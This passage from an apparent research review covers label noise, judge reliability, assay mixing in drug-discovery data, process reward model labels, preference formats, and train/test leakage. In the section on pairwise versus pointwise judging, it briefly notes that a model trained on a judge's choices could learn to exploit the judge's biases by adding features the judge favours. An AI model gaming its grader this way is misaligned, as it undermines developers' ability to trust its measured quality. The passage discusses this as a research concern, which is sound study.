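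These results probably depend on what the model already knows. Ten high-school questions cannot teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge it gained in pretraining. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before. They also say the results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as open scientific problems.

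In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that if judging a solution is easier than writing one, a reward model trained on easy problems might still grade hard ones. They used competition mathematics problems with official difficulty levels, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and a reward model on easy problems only. They then trained the language model further on problems of all levels, with the reward model as the only grader on the hard ones.

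| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Same, followed by reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Worked solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the model trained with only easy labels beat models trained on all levels, but most of its improvement came on easy problems. Its accuracy on the roughly 260 hard test problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more right answers and could easily be chance. With a different algorithm, iterative DPO, adding hard problems to training lowered accuracy on hard problems to 10.7%.

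The programming results are stronger evidence. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each task, and a reward model trained on introductory tasks picked one. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of interview-level tasks, compared with 6.0% for the model's single default answer. On the hardest tasks, the share solved rose from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. Choosing among existing answers also gives the language model less opportunity to exploit the reward model than training it on the reward model's scores does.

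### A different definition of "hard"

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, where they measured difficulty by which questions language models get wrong. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets and fitted a standard formula from educational testing. In this formula, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability σ(θ − β), where σ is the logistic function used for reward models.

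Researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. Gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap grew. Models sometimes did worse than before training on distant groups, whether those were easier or harder. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but the benefit soon disappeared on the harder half. The pattern was broadly similar in seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

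The studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between most human measures of difficulty and their own. A set of questions that people find hard therefore contains many that models find easy, which makes the earlier tests less demanding than they look. But human graders skip cases according to what people find hard, so the definitions used by Hase and colleagues better match the cases that actually go unlabelled. The new results show what may happen if those cases are also hard for models.

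Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one and left out tests at the training group's own difficulty level. Kordi and colleagues' results therefore do not show how much training on equally hard questions would have helped. Some of their groups had only about 100 questions, and they trained on these for five rounds. Their hardest group may also contain many questions with wrong answer keys, because strong models are marked wrong when they answer such questions correctly. Training on those questions could lower accuracy at every difficulty level.

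Like measurements of PGR, both kinds of experiment need true labels for the hard questions, so neither can test cases that nobody can label.

### Judges that reject right answers to hard problems

An automated judge that gives every answer a verdict may still reject so many right answers to hard problems that few of them reach the training data. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer over 4,000 problems and judge one another's answers without an answer key. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the share of right answers, averaged across the models, defined the problem's difficulty.

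Judges rejected a larger share of right answers as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi put the false-negative rate at 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A developer who collected 100 right answers from each group and kept those the judge accepted would have about 99 easy ones and 51 hard ones. In reinforcement learning, J on the hardest quarter could be at most 0.51, even if the judge never accepted a wrong answer.

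The judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a right answer when their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of wrong rejections on hard problems. On multiple-choice questions, this can make a judge worse than chance. If a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues found judges performing below chance on hard reasoning questions with few options.

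How often ordinary models accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty but depended heavily on which model wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. A judge's error rates measured early in training may therefore be too low once the model being trained has improved.

The 49.0% figure needs caution. The models that defined difficulty were also the judges, so a hard problem was one that most judges could not solve. An answer counted as right if its final result matched the key, so some rejected answers to multiple-choice questions may have been lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. A checker with a correct answer key would not have to solve the problem, and its mistakes might not depend on difficulty in the same way. Gupta and Joshi note that the measurements come from fixed sets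 of answers, and that nobody has yet confirmed the pattern during reinforcement learning.

### Dropping cases on which raters disagree

Developers sometimes deliberately create a gap in the labels by having several people label each case and discarding the cases on which they disagree. Suppose a dataset has 700 easy cases and 300 hard ones, each with two possible labels. Three raters label every case independently, and each is wrong on 10% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. All three agree on 511 easy cases and 84 hard ones, or about 60% of the total. Wei and colleagues' three workers agreed on about the same share.

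A majority vote would mislabel 12.5% of all 1,000 cases, while keeping only the unanimous labels lowers the error rate to about 3%. But this also reduces the share of hard cases from 30% to 14%, and 19 of the 84 hard cases that remain still have wrong labels.

What this does to the measured accuracy depends on where the developer applies the filter. Assume that a model trained on all the cases is right on 98% of easy ones and 60% of hard ones. Training on the unanimous cases alone might raise its accuracy on easy cases to 99%, because the labels are cleaner, and lower it on hard cases to 55%, because it has seen fewer of them. With true labels for the test, the results would be:

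| | Tested on all cases | Tested on unanimous cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on all cases** | 86.6% | 92.6% |
| **Trained on unanimous cases** | 85.8% | 92.8% |

Filtering only the test set adds 6 points to the score of an unchanged model. Filtering only the training set slightly lowers accuracy on the full test here. A developer who filtered both would see a small improvement and conclude that the filter had helped. With other numbers, cleaner labels could outweigh the loss of hard cases, as may have happened when Uzunoğlu and colleagues' agreement filter helped one student model and harmed another. Only a test that includes the disputed cases can show which effect is larger.

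Disputed cases also differ from the rest in more than difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that answers on which automated checkers disagreed were mostly wrong, so dropping them from a test would remove more of a model's failures than of its successes. When raters disagree because they hold different standards, as with comments that only some people find offensive, the filter removes the cases for which the developer has to choose a standard. The predictor will still classify such comments in use, without having been trained or tested on them.

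Unanimous labels are also less reliable than the example suggests if raters share their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Cases that mislead all the raters in the same way pass the filter, so systematic errors make up a larger share of the wrong labels that remain. Developers can still filter their training data, as long as they test on the full range of cases and have experts label a random sample of the cases the raters disagreed on.

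## Repeated measurements and pooled label types

Pooling different measurement types in one column can mislead a predictor even when every label is accurate. Drug-discovery data are useful for studying this problem because laboratories have often measured the same compound in several ways.

### Offsets and scales

A simple model for numeric labels is:

label = offset + scale × true value + random error

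Each measurement type has its own offset and scale. A grader who takes a point off every answer has an offset of −1, and one who uses only the middle of a 1-to-5 range has a scale below 1.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of two label types, with the same scale but offsets that differ by *d*. Each offset is *d*/2 from their average, so if the type is unrelated to the true value, mixing the two adds (*d*/2)² = *d*²/4 to the variance of the labels. If *d* is 0.7 and the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, mixing raises the error variance from 0.09 to 0.21.

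If the label type can't be predicted from a case's features, the offsets act like random errors and average out over many labels. If it can always be predicted, the predictor learns the offsets as part of the true value and rates cases of one type 0.7 higher than equally good cases of the other. This error improves the predictor's score on a test set with the same mixture of types, because the test labels contain the same offsets. If the features point to the right type 90% of the time, the predicted gap is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the predictor can fit 64% of the variance that the offsets add.

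A developer who knows each label's type can estimate the difference in offsets, *d*, from cases measured both ways. When the scales are equal, subtracting one label from the other cancels the true value. If the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5, then 50 such cases give *d* with a standard error of 0.1. If there are no such cases and the types cover different kinds of case, she needs outside information to tell an offset from a real difference between the cases.

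### IC50 and Ki

ChEMBL, a public database of drug-discovery measurements, mostly records potency as *IC50* or *Ki*. IC50 is the concentration of a compound that halves a biological response, such as the speed of an enzyme's reaction. Ki measures how tightly the compound binds to a protein, given as the concentration at which the compound would occupy half of the protein molecules if nothing competed with it. Researchers usually convert both to a logarithmic scale on which one unit is a tenfold difference and higher values mean greater potency.

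IC50 depends on how the laboratory runs the assay. Many drugs compete with the enzyme's substrate, the molecule it normally acts on, so the more substrate there is, the more of the drug it takes to halve the reaction. In the simplest case:

IC50 = Ki × (1 + substrate concentration / Km)

Km is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme works at half its maximum speed. If one laboratory sets the substrate concentration equal to Km and another sets it nine times higher, their IC50 values will be 2 × Ki and 10 × Ki. Both laboratories measured correctly, but their values differ fivefold, or by 0.7 logarithmic units, which is the *d* in the example above. Ki should not depend on the substrate, so chemists expected Ki values from different laboratories to agree better.

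A predictor can often infer the assay from the compound, because chemists tend to test a series of similar compounds in one assay. Schiebroek, Landrum and Riniker (2026), in *Balancing Data Quantity and Quality*, measured the similarity between compounds on a scale where 1 means the most similar. The median was 0.51 for compounds in the same assay. For compounds tested against the same protein in different assays, it was 0.20, about the same as for compounds picked at random.

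### How well assays agree

Kalliokoski, Kramer and colleagues (2013), in *Comparability of Mixed IC50 Data*, looked for compounds in ChEMBL that different laboratories had tested against the same protein. Many apparent repeats were copies of a value from an earlier paper, so they removed pairs with identical values, pairs that differed by exactly 3, 6 or 9 log units (which suggests a unit error) and pairs from papers with an author in common. This left 20,356 pairs of IC50 measurements.

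They estimated from the spread of the differences that the error in a single IC50 value has a standard deviation of 0.68 logarithmic units, about 25% more than they found for Ki. They concluded that mixing IC50 values from different assays adds only "a moderate amount of noise". They did not correct for differences between IC50 assays, but they proposed a correction for adding Ki values to a set of IC50 values. On the logarithmic scale, Ki values were 0.35 higher on average, and once the researchers subtracted this offset, the two kinds of measurement agreed about as well as IC50 values did with each other.

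When two label types are mixed equally, an offset of 0.35 between them adds only 0.03 to the variance, compared with 0.46 from disagreement among IC50 values. Ordinary measurement error explains only about 0.04 of that 0.46, judging by two assays that Kalliokoski and colleagues' own company repeated over time, where the standard deviation was about 0.2. The other 0.42 must come from differences between assays and laboratories and from mistakes in the database. If it all came from an offset between two equally common types of assay, that offset would have to be 1.3 units, or about twentyfold.

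The researchers also checked some pairs against the original papers. Of ten pairs that differed by 2.5 units, eight contained an error, such as a wrong unit or the wrong variant of a protein. Of ten that differed by 1.1 units, or about tenfold, one was clearly wrong and two were doubtful. The largest disagreements therefore came mostly from clerical errors, but most tenfold disagreements were between values that the papers had reported for the same compound and protein.

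Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, were much more critical of mixing. Their minimal curation removed little more than likely copies and unit errors. Their strict curation also required the assays to come from different papers and match in the conditions ChEMBL records, such as the organism and cell type.

| | Minimal curation | Strict curation |
|---|---|---|
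| IC50 pairs more than tenfold apart | 27% | 13% |
| IC50 pairs more than twofold apart | 64% | 48% |
| Median difference between IC50 values, in logarithmic units | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Compounds in the IC50 comparison | 38,022 | 340 |
| Ki pairs more than tenfold apart | 30% | 32% |

Strict curation removed about 99% of the compounds from the IC50 comparison, so the improved figures come from a small and possibly unusual set. It did not improve the Ki comparison, largely because a group of papers on one enzyme, all with the same corresponding author, sometimes reported inconsistent values for the same compounds. When Landrum and Riniker removed 239 affected assays, the share of Ki pairs more than tenfold apart fell to 25%, but only 115 compounds remained. They found these papers only by going back to the original publications, because the recorded conditions did not distinguish them.

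The two studies found almost the same amount of noise but reached different conclusions about mixing measurements. Roughly 70% of Kalliokoski and colleagues' pairs were within a factor of ten, as were 73% of Landrum and Riniker's minimally curated pairs. Kalliokoski and colleagues judged the noise in IC50 values against that in Ki values, which were already noisy. They were also thinking of broad searches across many proteins, where errors partly cancel out, and they advised researchers to check the original papers before relying on a few values. Landrum and Riniker judged the noise against the twofold difference they expected from experimental error and the agreement they could get by matching conditions. They wanted data for training and testing predictors, and a test set in which a quarter of repeated measurements differ by more than a factor of ten is too noisy to show small differences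 between predictors.

### Training on matched or mixed assays

Schiebroek and colleagues tested whether cleaner data produce better predictors. They chose 422 assays of 20 to 50 compounds each, covering 24 proteins, and used each assay in turn as a test set. Because all the labels in a test set came from one assay, offsets between assays could not distort comparisons between test compounds. A predictor also could not score well by learning the test assay's offset, because it had not trained on any labels from that assay.

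For each test assay, they trained predictors in three ways:

- on other assays whose recorded conditions matched those of the test assay
- on all assays for the same protein, pooled in one column
- on all assays, with each set of conditions as a separate task

In the third approach, one neural network learns a shared description of the compounds but has a separate output for each set of conditions. In principle, it can learn each type's offset and scale while using all the data. For the first two approaches, the researchers trained both neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

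None of the three approaches was meaningfully better than the others. The random forest trained on all conditions ranked compounds best on the median test set, while the one trained on matched conditions had the smallest median error, though not by a significant margin. No predictor was consistently best across the 422 tests, and all of them ranked compounds poorly.

Matching the conditions removed little noise and roughly halved the number of labels. The median difference between repeated measurements fell only from 0.41 to 0.36 units, and the share of pairs more than tenfold apart fell from 14% to 12%. Landrum and Riniker's reductions were larger because their minimally curated data were noisier than the pooled data to begin with, and their matching was stricter. If the error variance is proportional to the square of the median difference, matching reduced it by about 23%. But halving the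 number of labels doubles the variance of an average, so the matched data were worse for averaging out random errors.

The pooled set's extra data didn't clearly help either, perhaps because the added compounds were hardly any more similar to the test compounds. The separate-task network typically had 28 tasks, most with only about 12 measurements, which is very few for learning a separate output. Multitask training has worked better on industrial data about how the body absorbs and eliminates drugs, where each task had far more measurements and the compounds were probably more varied.

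The experiment compared two similar levels of noise, so its null result doesn't show that label noise is harmless. It also didn't test curation as strict as Landrum and Riniker's, which removed more noise from the IC50 data and still left 34 datasets with at least 500 compounds each. Matching conditions in ChEMBL leaves some offsets in place, because laboratories often leave the fields for these conditions blank. The fields that Schiebroek and colleagues matched also don't include substrate concentration, so two "matching" IC50 assays could still differ fivefold for the reason given above.

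The experiment might also have missed a modest benefit. The neural networks' median error typically varied by 0.31 units between the best and worst of five runs that differed only in random seed. Averaging over runs and over 422 tests reduces this problem, but predictors that barely learn the task are a poor test of whether better labels help. The result does support the narrower conclusion that matching the recorded conditions alone is unlikely to help much when predicting the potency of new compounds from public data of this size.

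### Step labels in mathematical reasoning

AI graders can also produce labels that look alike but measure different things. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Its training labels can come from people or a judging model checking each step. A cheaper method is to have a language model continue the solution from a given step several times and count how often it reaches the right final answer.

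This success rate measures the chance of finishing correctly, which depends on the problem and the model as well as the step. In one common version, a step counts as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If the model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%, so the step will probably be labelled correct. On a hard problem, the model might succeed only 5% of the time even from a correct step. The chance of at least one success is then 34%, so the step will probably be labelled wrong.

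*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the three sources of labels on two tests. In Best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and the score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The score, F1, is low if the model does badly on either flawed or correct solutions.

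| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 and ProcessBench rank the label sources in opposite order. The Best-of-8 scores are within a point of each other, while the ProcessBench scores differ much more. All the Best-of-8 scores are below the 66.2 obtained by taking the most common of the eight answers. The human labels are not perfectly comparable with the others because they came from a separate, smaller dataset, but the judging model and the success-rate method labelled the same solutions.

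Best-of-8 favours success-rate labels because both depend only on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues manually checked solutions with right answers and found that many contained a wrong step, especially on harder problems. A reward model that correctly marks down such a solution may score lower on Best-of-8. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the model trained on human labels located the error 38% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on a public set of success-rate labels.

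The model trained on success-rate labels did best on ProcessBench's easiest problems, scoring 74.0 against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On the hardest problems, it scored 19.8 against 44.3 and recognised only 54% of fully correct solutions. We would expect this if the labels reflect a problem's difficulty as well as errors in the solution. A language model can usually complete a correct partial solution to an easy problem, so repeated failure is good evidence of a mistake. Failure is weaker evidence on hard problems because the model often fails even when the partial solution is correct.

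The type of label also affects how a developer should combine the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest gives a sensible score for the solution. If each score is the probability that the solution will eventually succeed, the last score already reflects all the earlier steps, and multiplying the scores counts the same information repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on success rates, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on the other two kinds of label.

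They then used success rates and the judging model together, keeping only solutions where both put the first error in the same place. This kept about 40% of the data, and training on it did about as well on ProcessBench as training on the judge's labels for the full set. Agreement between two procedures is better evidence than more labels from one, but the filter drops disputed cases, as requiring unanimous raters does. *SCAN* (2025) instead treats success-rate labels as noisy and tries to make training robust to the noise. The examples above suggest that much of this noise is systematic, so methods designed for random errors may not be enough.

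### Pooling choices, ratings and rubric scores

Preference data come in several formats, and each loses different information. A pairwise choice shows only which answer the grader preferred, but the grader's strictness or leniency doesn't affect it, because any offset that applies to both answers cancels. With ratings, graders with different standards will score the same answer differently, and two answers can get the same rating even when one is slightly better.

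Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected the comparisons that Afsharrad and colleagues later corrupted. Annotators rated both answers from 1 to 5 before comparing them. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of the preference at 0.90, but when two answers had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Agreement between ratings and preferences may be higher here than in most pooled datasets, because people who have just rated two answers will probably make a choice that matches their ratings.

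The researchers trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each format and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Neither format was clearly better once training used the strength of each choice. Using both gave the best result, but only by 0.7 points over ratings alone. The method keeps the two formats separate by training the model first to predict ratings and then, starting from those parameters, to predict choices, with a loss function suited to each. Early results were worse when Wang and colleagues turned ratings into choices by comparing the two scores. Lambert notes that developers commonly train on choices alone, and that some early projects collected eight levels of preference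 but reduced them to two for training.

Mixed label types can also distort a test. Part of RewardBench's difficult chat category uses human judgements as the answer key and part uses GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues' best model scored 85.7%, against 91.4% for a competitor, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The two were within 2.2 points on the human-labelled parts, but Wang and colleagues' model was 11 to 19 points behind on the GPT-4-labelled parts. They suggest that the competitor had learned GPT-4's preferences, because its training data included GPT-4's judgements. If so, this raised its pooled score, much as a predictor can score higher on a mixture of assays by learning their offsets.

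An automated judge may give one answer the higher score but choose the other in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes this inconsistency to the information lost when a judge has to give a whole-number score, and reduces it by using the judge's probabilities for all the possible scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) measures consistency by converting ratings into choices and counting how often they match the recorded choices. This simple check works for any dataset with both ratings and direct comparisons.

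Rounding alone does not explain some of these contradictions. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers irrelevant features that judges tend to like. This reversed about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of absolute scores. A language model trained on a judge's choices could learn to exploit these errors by adding such features. However, *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found that pairwise comparison was usually the best way for a judge to pick the top answer from several. The safer format therefore seems to depend on whether the answers come from a model that has had a chance to adapt to the judge.

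According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), missing steps and partial credit matter more when a student's solution is scored against a rubric and a reference answer than in an open-ended comparison. A solution that skips a step might lose marks under the rubric but win a comparison because it is easier to read. No offset or scale could reconcile those two labels, because they would rank the solutions differently.

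Experiments that combine many types of feedback have mostly avoided this problem. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, for control tasks such as making a virtual robot walk. They trained a separate reward model for each type, with a suitable loss, and designed a way to combine the models. *MAVRL* (2026) instead trains one reward model on several types. In a grid world, ratings identified the goal but little around it, while signals to stop identified the areas to avoid. Training on both, along with demonstrations and comparisons, recovered the true reward closely. These types complement each other because they all describe the same reward. Metz and colleagues generated every type from one known reward function, so their simulated graders could be noisy but couldn't disagree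 about what was good.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) pooled labels from graders who disagree, although all the labels were pairwise choices. They combined 45,000 choices by Chatbot Arena users with 110,000 by Gemini 3 Flash. When every label counted equally, the mixture produced a better reward model than Gemini's labels alone but did not beat the human labels alone, although it was more than three times as large.

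They then gave each label its own weight. Their method trains the reward model, calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the model's loss on a small set of high-quality comparisons, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. With these weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. In another test, a reward model trained on unweighted Arena choices had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding comparisons, barely better than the 0.693 that guessing would give. Weighting the same choices lowered the loss to 0.557.

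The method gives more weight to labels that help predict the high-quality set, so the people who label that set decide which grader's judgement counts. The method can discount a grader who is often wrong about a certain kind of case without anyone identifying the fault. It cannot convert one measurement type into another, because a weight changes how much a label counts but not its value.

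## Comparisons of ways to split training and test data

Even with perfect labels, a test score depends on which cases the developer holds out. A predictor that does well on cases like its training data may do much worse on unfamiliar ones, so each way of splitting the data supports a different claim about how well the predictor will do in future use.

### Which claim each split supports

| Split | How the developer divides the data | Claim that a good score supports |
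|---|---|---|
| Random | Each case goes to training or test by chance | The predictor works on new cases from the same mixture |
| Grouped | Cases that share an item, such as a question or a compound, stay together | It works on new questions or compounds |
| Similarity-based | Cases that resemble each other stay together | It works on new kinds of question or compound |
| Time-based | Older cases go to training and newer ones to the test | It works on cases that arrive later |
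| Leave-one-grader-out | All the cases of one grader go to the test | It works on cases that a new grader has labelled |

In every row, "works" means agreeing with the test labels, so errors in those labels affect all five claims.

The right split depends on how people will use the predictor. A company that gives every job applicant the same 50 questions needs a predictor that can grade new answers to old questions, and a random split tests that. If the company writes new questions every year, it should keep all the answers to a question together, in either the training data or the test data. Schiebroek and colleagues used this kind of grouped split, holding out one assay at a time.

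Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, warn that a similarity-based split underestimates a predictor's performance if the cases it will be used on resemble the training data. A near-copy of a test case in the training set is leakage only if the training data would not contain near-copies of the cases the predictor will be used on.

### Looking up old labels

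Suppose 100 of the engineer's 200 test answers are light rewordings of answers in the training set. She gives both versions of an answer the same mark, including the 10% that she marks wrongly. A simple program copies the mark of the matching training answer if there is one and otherwise guesses at random.

| | 100 answers with a near-copy | 100 answers without | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the engineer's marks | 100% | 50% | 75% |
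| True accuracy | 90% | 50% | 70% |

On the answers with a near-copy, the program scores higher than a perfect predictor, which would get only 90% because it would not match the engineer's ten mistakes. If her mistakes were random and independent between the two versions, the program would match her marks on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of these answers. Near-copies therefore inflate a score most when the grader repeats her mistakes. A grouped split, which keeps each answer and its rewordings in the same set, would lower the program's score to 50%, its score on new answers.

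Leakage is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed the literature in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* and found 17 fields in which researchers had reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. They distinguish eight types, from textbook errors to unsolved research problems. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's website of the same name had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The mathematics benchmarks that Qwen2.5 probably saw in pretraining would be another example.

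These totals can't give an error rate for all of science, because they come from researchers who were looking for errors. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the survey's preprint, lists individual reviews that found problems in 11 of 58 papers examined in software engineering, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 21 of 24 in one area of medicine.

Leakage can also change which method looks best. Complex machine-learning models had seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in those studies, the complex models were not substantively better.

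### Close matches in binding data

Drug-discovery research provides a detailed example of lookup. PDBbind is a database of about 19,400 *complexes*, each a protein with a small molecule bound to it. Each complex is labelled with its binding strength, on the same logarithmic scale as the ChEMBL data. Developers often train on PDBbind and test on CASF2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes that they leave out of training.

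In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared each test complex in CASF2016 and an older version of the benchmark with every training complex. They counted two complexes as a close match if the proteins had similar shapes, similar molecules sat in similar positions, and the labels differed by no more than one unit. They found nearly 600 close matches, involving 49% of the test complexes.

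They then wrote a lookup program that finds the five most similar training complexes and averages their labels. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the test labels, competitive with some published neural networks. A version that compared only the small molecules and ignored the protein reached 0.707.

Graber and colleagues removed 711 training complexes (4%) that closely matched a test complex or contained almost the same molecule with a similar label. They removed another 1,451 to reduce repetition within the training set and called the result CleanSplit. The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on CASF2016, in logarithmic units.

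| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five with the most similar molecules | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| Pafnucy, a neural network from 2018 | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, Graber and colleagues' own network | 1.223 | 1.308 |

The lookup program's correlation fell from 0.716 to 0.653. Pafnucy's error rose by 42%, leaving it only moderately better than lookup. GenScore, a more recent network, had a much smaller relative drop in performance, with an error of 1.362 on CleanSplit. That figure slightly understates its error, because the benchmark's script rescales GenScore's output to fit the test labels. Pafnucy and GenScore were the only published models that Graber and colleagues managed to retrain. For most of the others, the code, training instructions or data were not public.

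Graber and colleagues also tested GEMS without any information about the protein, so it could not learn about binding. Its error was 1.424 with the original training data, still better than several published models, and rose to 1.572 with CleanSplit.

The original training data contained no close match for 144 of the 285 test complexes. Trained on that data, GEMS had an error of 1.483 on these 144 and 1.223 on the whole test set, which implies an error of roughly 0.9 on the other 141. Training on CleanSplit lowered the error on the 144 complexes to 1.367, even though CleanSplit has fewer examples. Graber and colleagues think that repetition in the original data encourages a network to memorise clusters of similar complexes.

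The filter removes a training complex that resembles a test complex only if their labels also agree. Suppose a test complex has a label of 7.0 and the training set contains two near-copies with labels of 6.8 and 8.5. The filter removes the first and keeps the second, so a lookup program will predict 8.5. Graber and colleagues keep such cases deliberately, because small changes to a molecule can greatly change how it binds. But some of these differences will be measurement errors, given how often Landrum and Riniker found repeated measurements more than tenfold apart. The filtered test may therefore be harder than a test on unfamiliar complexes, since some of the remaining matches are misleading. The same rule defined the 144 complexes without a close match, so some of them may also have misleading near-copies in the training set.

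### Other rules for separating the data

*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2023) reorganised the whole database instead of removing a few training complexes. No training protein may match more than 50% of the sequence of a protein in the validation or test set. The similarity limit for small molecules is 0.99, which excludes little more than identical ones, so very similar molecules can appear on both sides of the split. The rule does not use labels, so it does not favour misleading matches.

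They retrained four models on the new training set and compared them with the original versions, some of which had been trained on complexes now in the test set. They also collected 115 complexes from after 2020 that met the same similarity limits. The table gives typical errors in kilocalories per mole. One logarithmic unit is about 1.4 kilocalories per mole.

| Model | New test set: original | New test set: retrained | Later complexes: original | Later complexes: retrained |
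|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85 | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| IGN | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| RF-Score | 1.89 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| DeepDTA | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 1.72 |

Retraining made the three machine-learning models (IGN, RF-Score and DeepDTA) look worse on the new test set, because their original training data had included some of the test answers. It improved every model on the later complexes. The original version of DeepDTA had the lowest error of all on the new test set, but the highest of the three machine-learning models on the later complexes. AutoDock Vina has only six adjustable parameters, so it could not memorise much.

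Li and colleagues attribute the improvement on later complexes to more diverse training data. They also cleaned the data used to retrain the models, and the test set had only 115 complexes, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the split.

DataSAIL, the program by Joeres and colleagues, sets no limit on individual matches. It minimises the total similarity between cases on different sides of the split. The leakage score for a split is:

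leakage = total similarity between cases in different sets / total similarity between all pairs of cases

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina report in an *Addendum* (2026) that DataSAIL's strictest split of Li and colleagues' data scores 0.428, compared with 0.448 for the original split (lower is better). This comparison favours DataSAIL because DataSAIL minimises this score. Even so, the existing split of PINDER, a dataset of protein pairs, did better than DataSAIL's, scoring 0.007 against 0.014.

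A split can have a low total similarity between its training and test cases and still have a serious leak. Suppose a split has ten training cases and ten test cases, and all 100 pairs have a similarity of 0.1, for a total of 10. Another split of the same size has one exact copy, with a similarity of 1, and 99 pairs with a similarity of 0.05, for a total of about 6. The second split scores better, but a predictor can look up one of its ten test answers. A developer worried about lookup should therefore check the closest match for each test case as well as the total.

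Splitting by date still leaves similar proteins and drugs in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues point out that chemists keep developing new drugs for well-known proteins and testing old drugs on new proteins. For PLINDER, another collection of complexes, the time-based split has a leakage score of 0.368, compared with 0.068 for its makers' similarity-based split. If future projects will also involve many familiar proteins, a model's test score on the time-based split may still be more realistic.

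### New enzymes and new molecules

When each case pairs two kinds of item, the developer can hold out new items of either kind. In *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*, Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026) retrained four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

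| What is new in the test | AUROC of the four models |
|---|---|
| Enzymes, by the dataset's original rule | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Groups of similar enzymes | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Individual molecules | 0.57 to 0.79 |
| Groups of similar molecules | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Groups of both | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The models' success depended almost entirely on whether the training data contained the same or similar molecules. The original split controlled the similarity of enzymes but not of molecules. Because the dataset has about 12,000 enzymes but only about 1,350 molecules, most molecules could appear in both the training and test data.

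The strictest split also discards data, which could have caused some of the decline. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues checked this by applying the original splitting rule to the smaller dataset. The models still reached 0.89 to 0.94, so losing data explains little of the fall to about 0.5.

### New annotators and new sources of preferences

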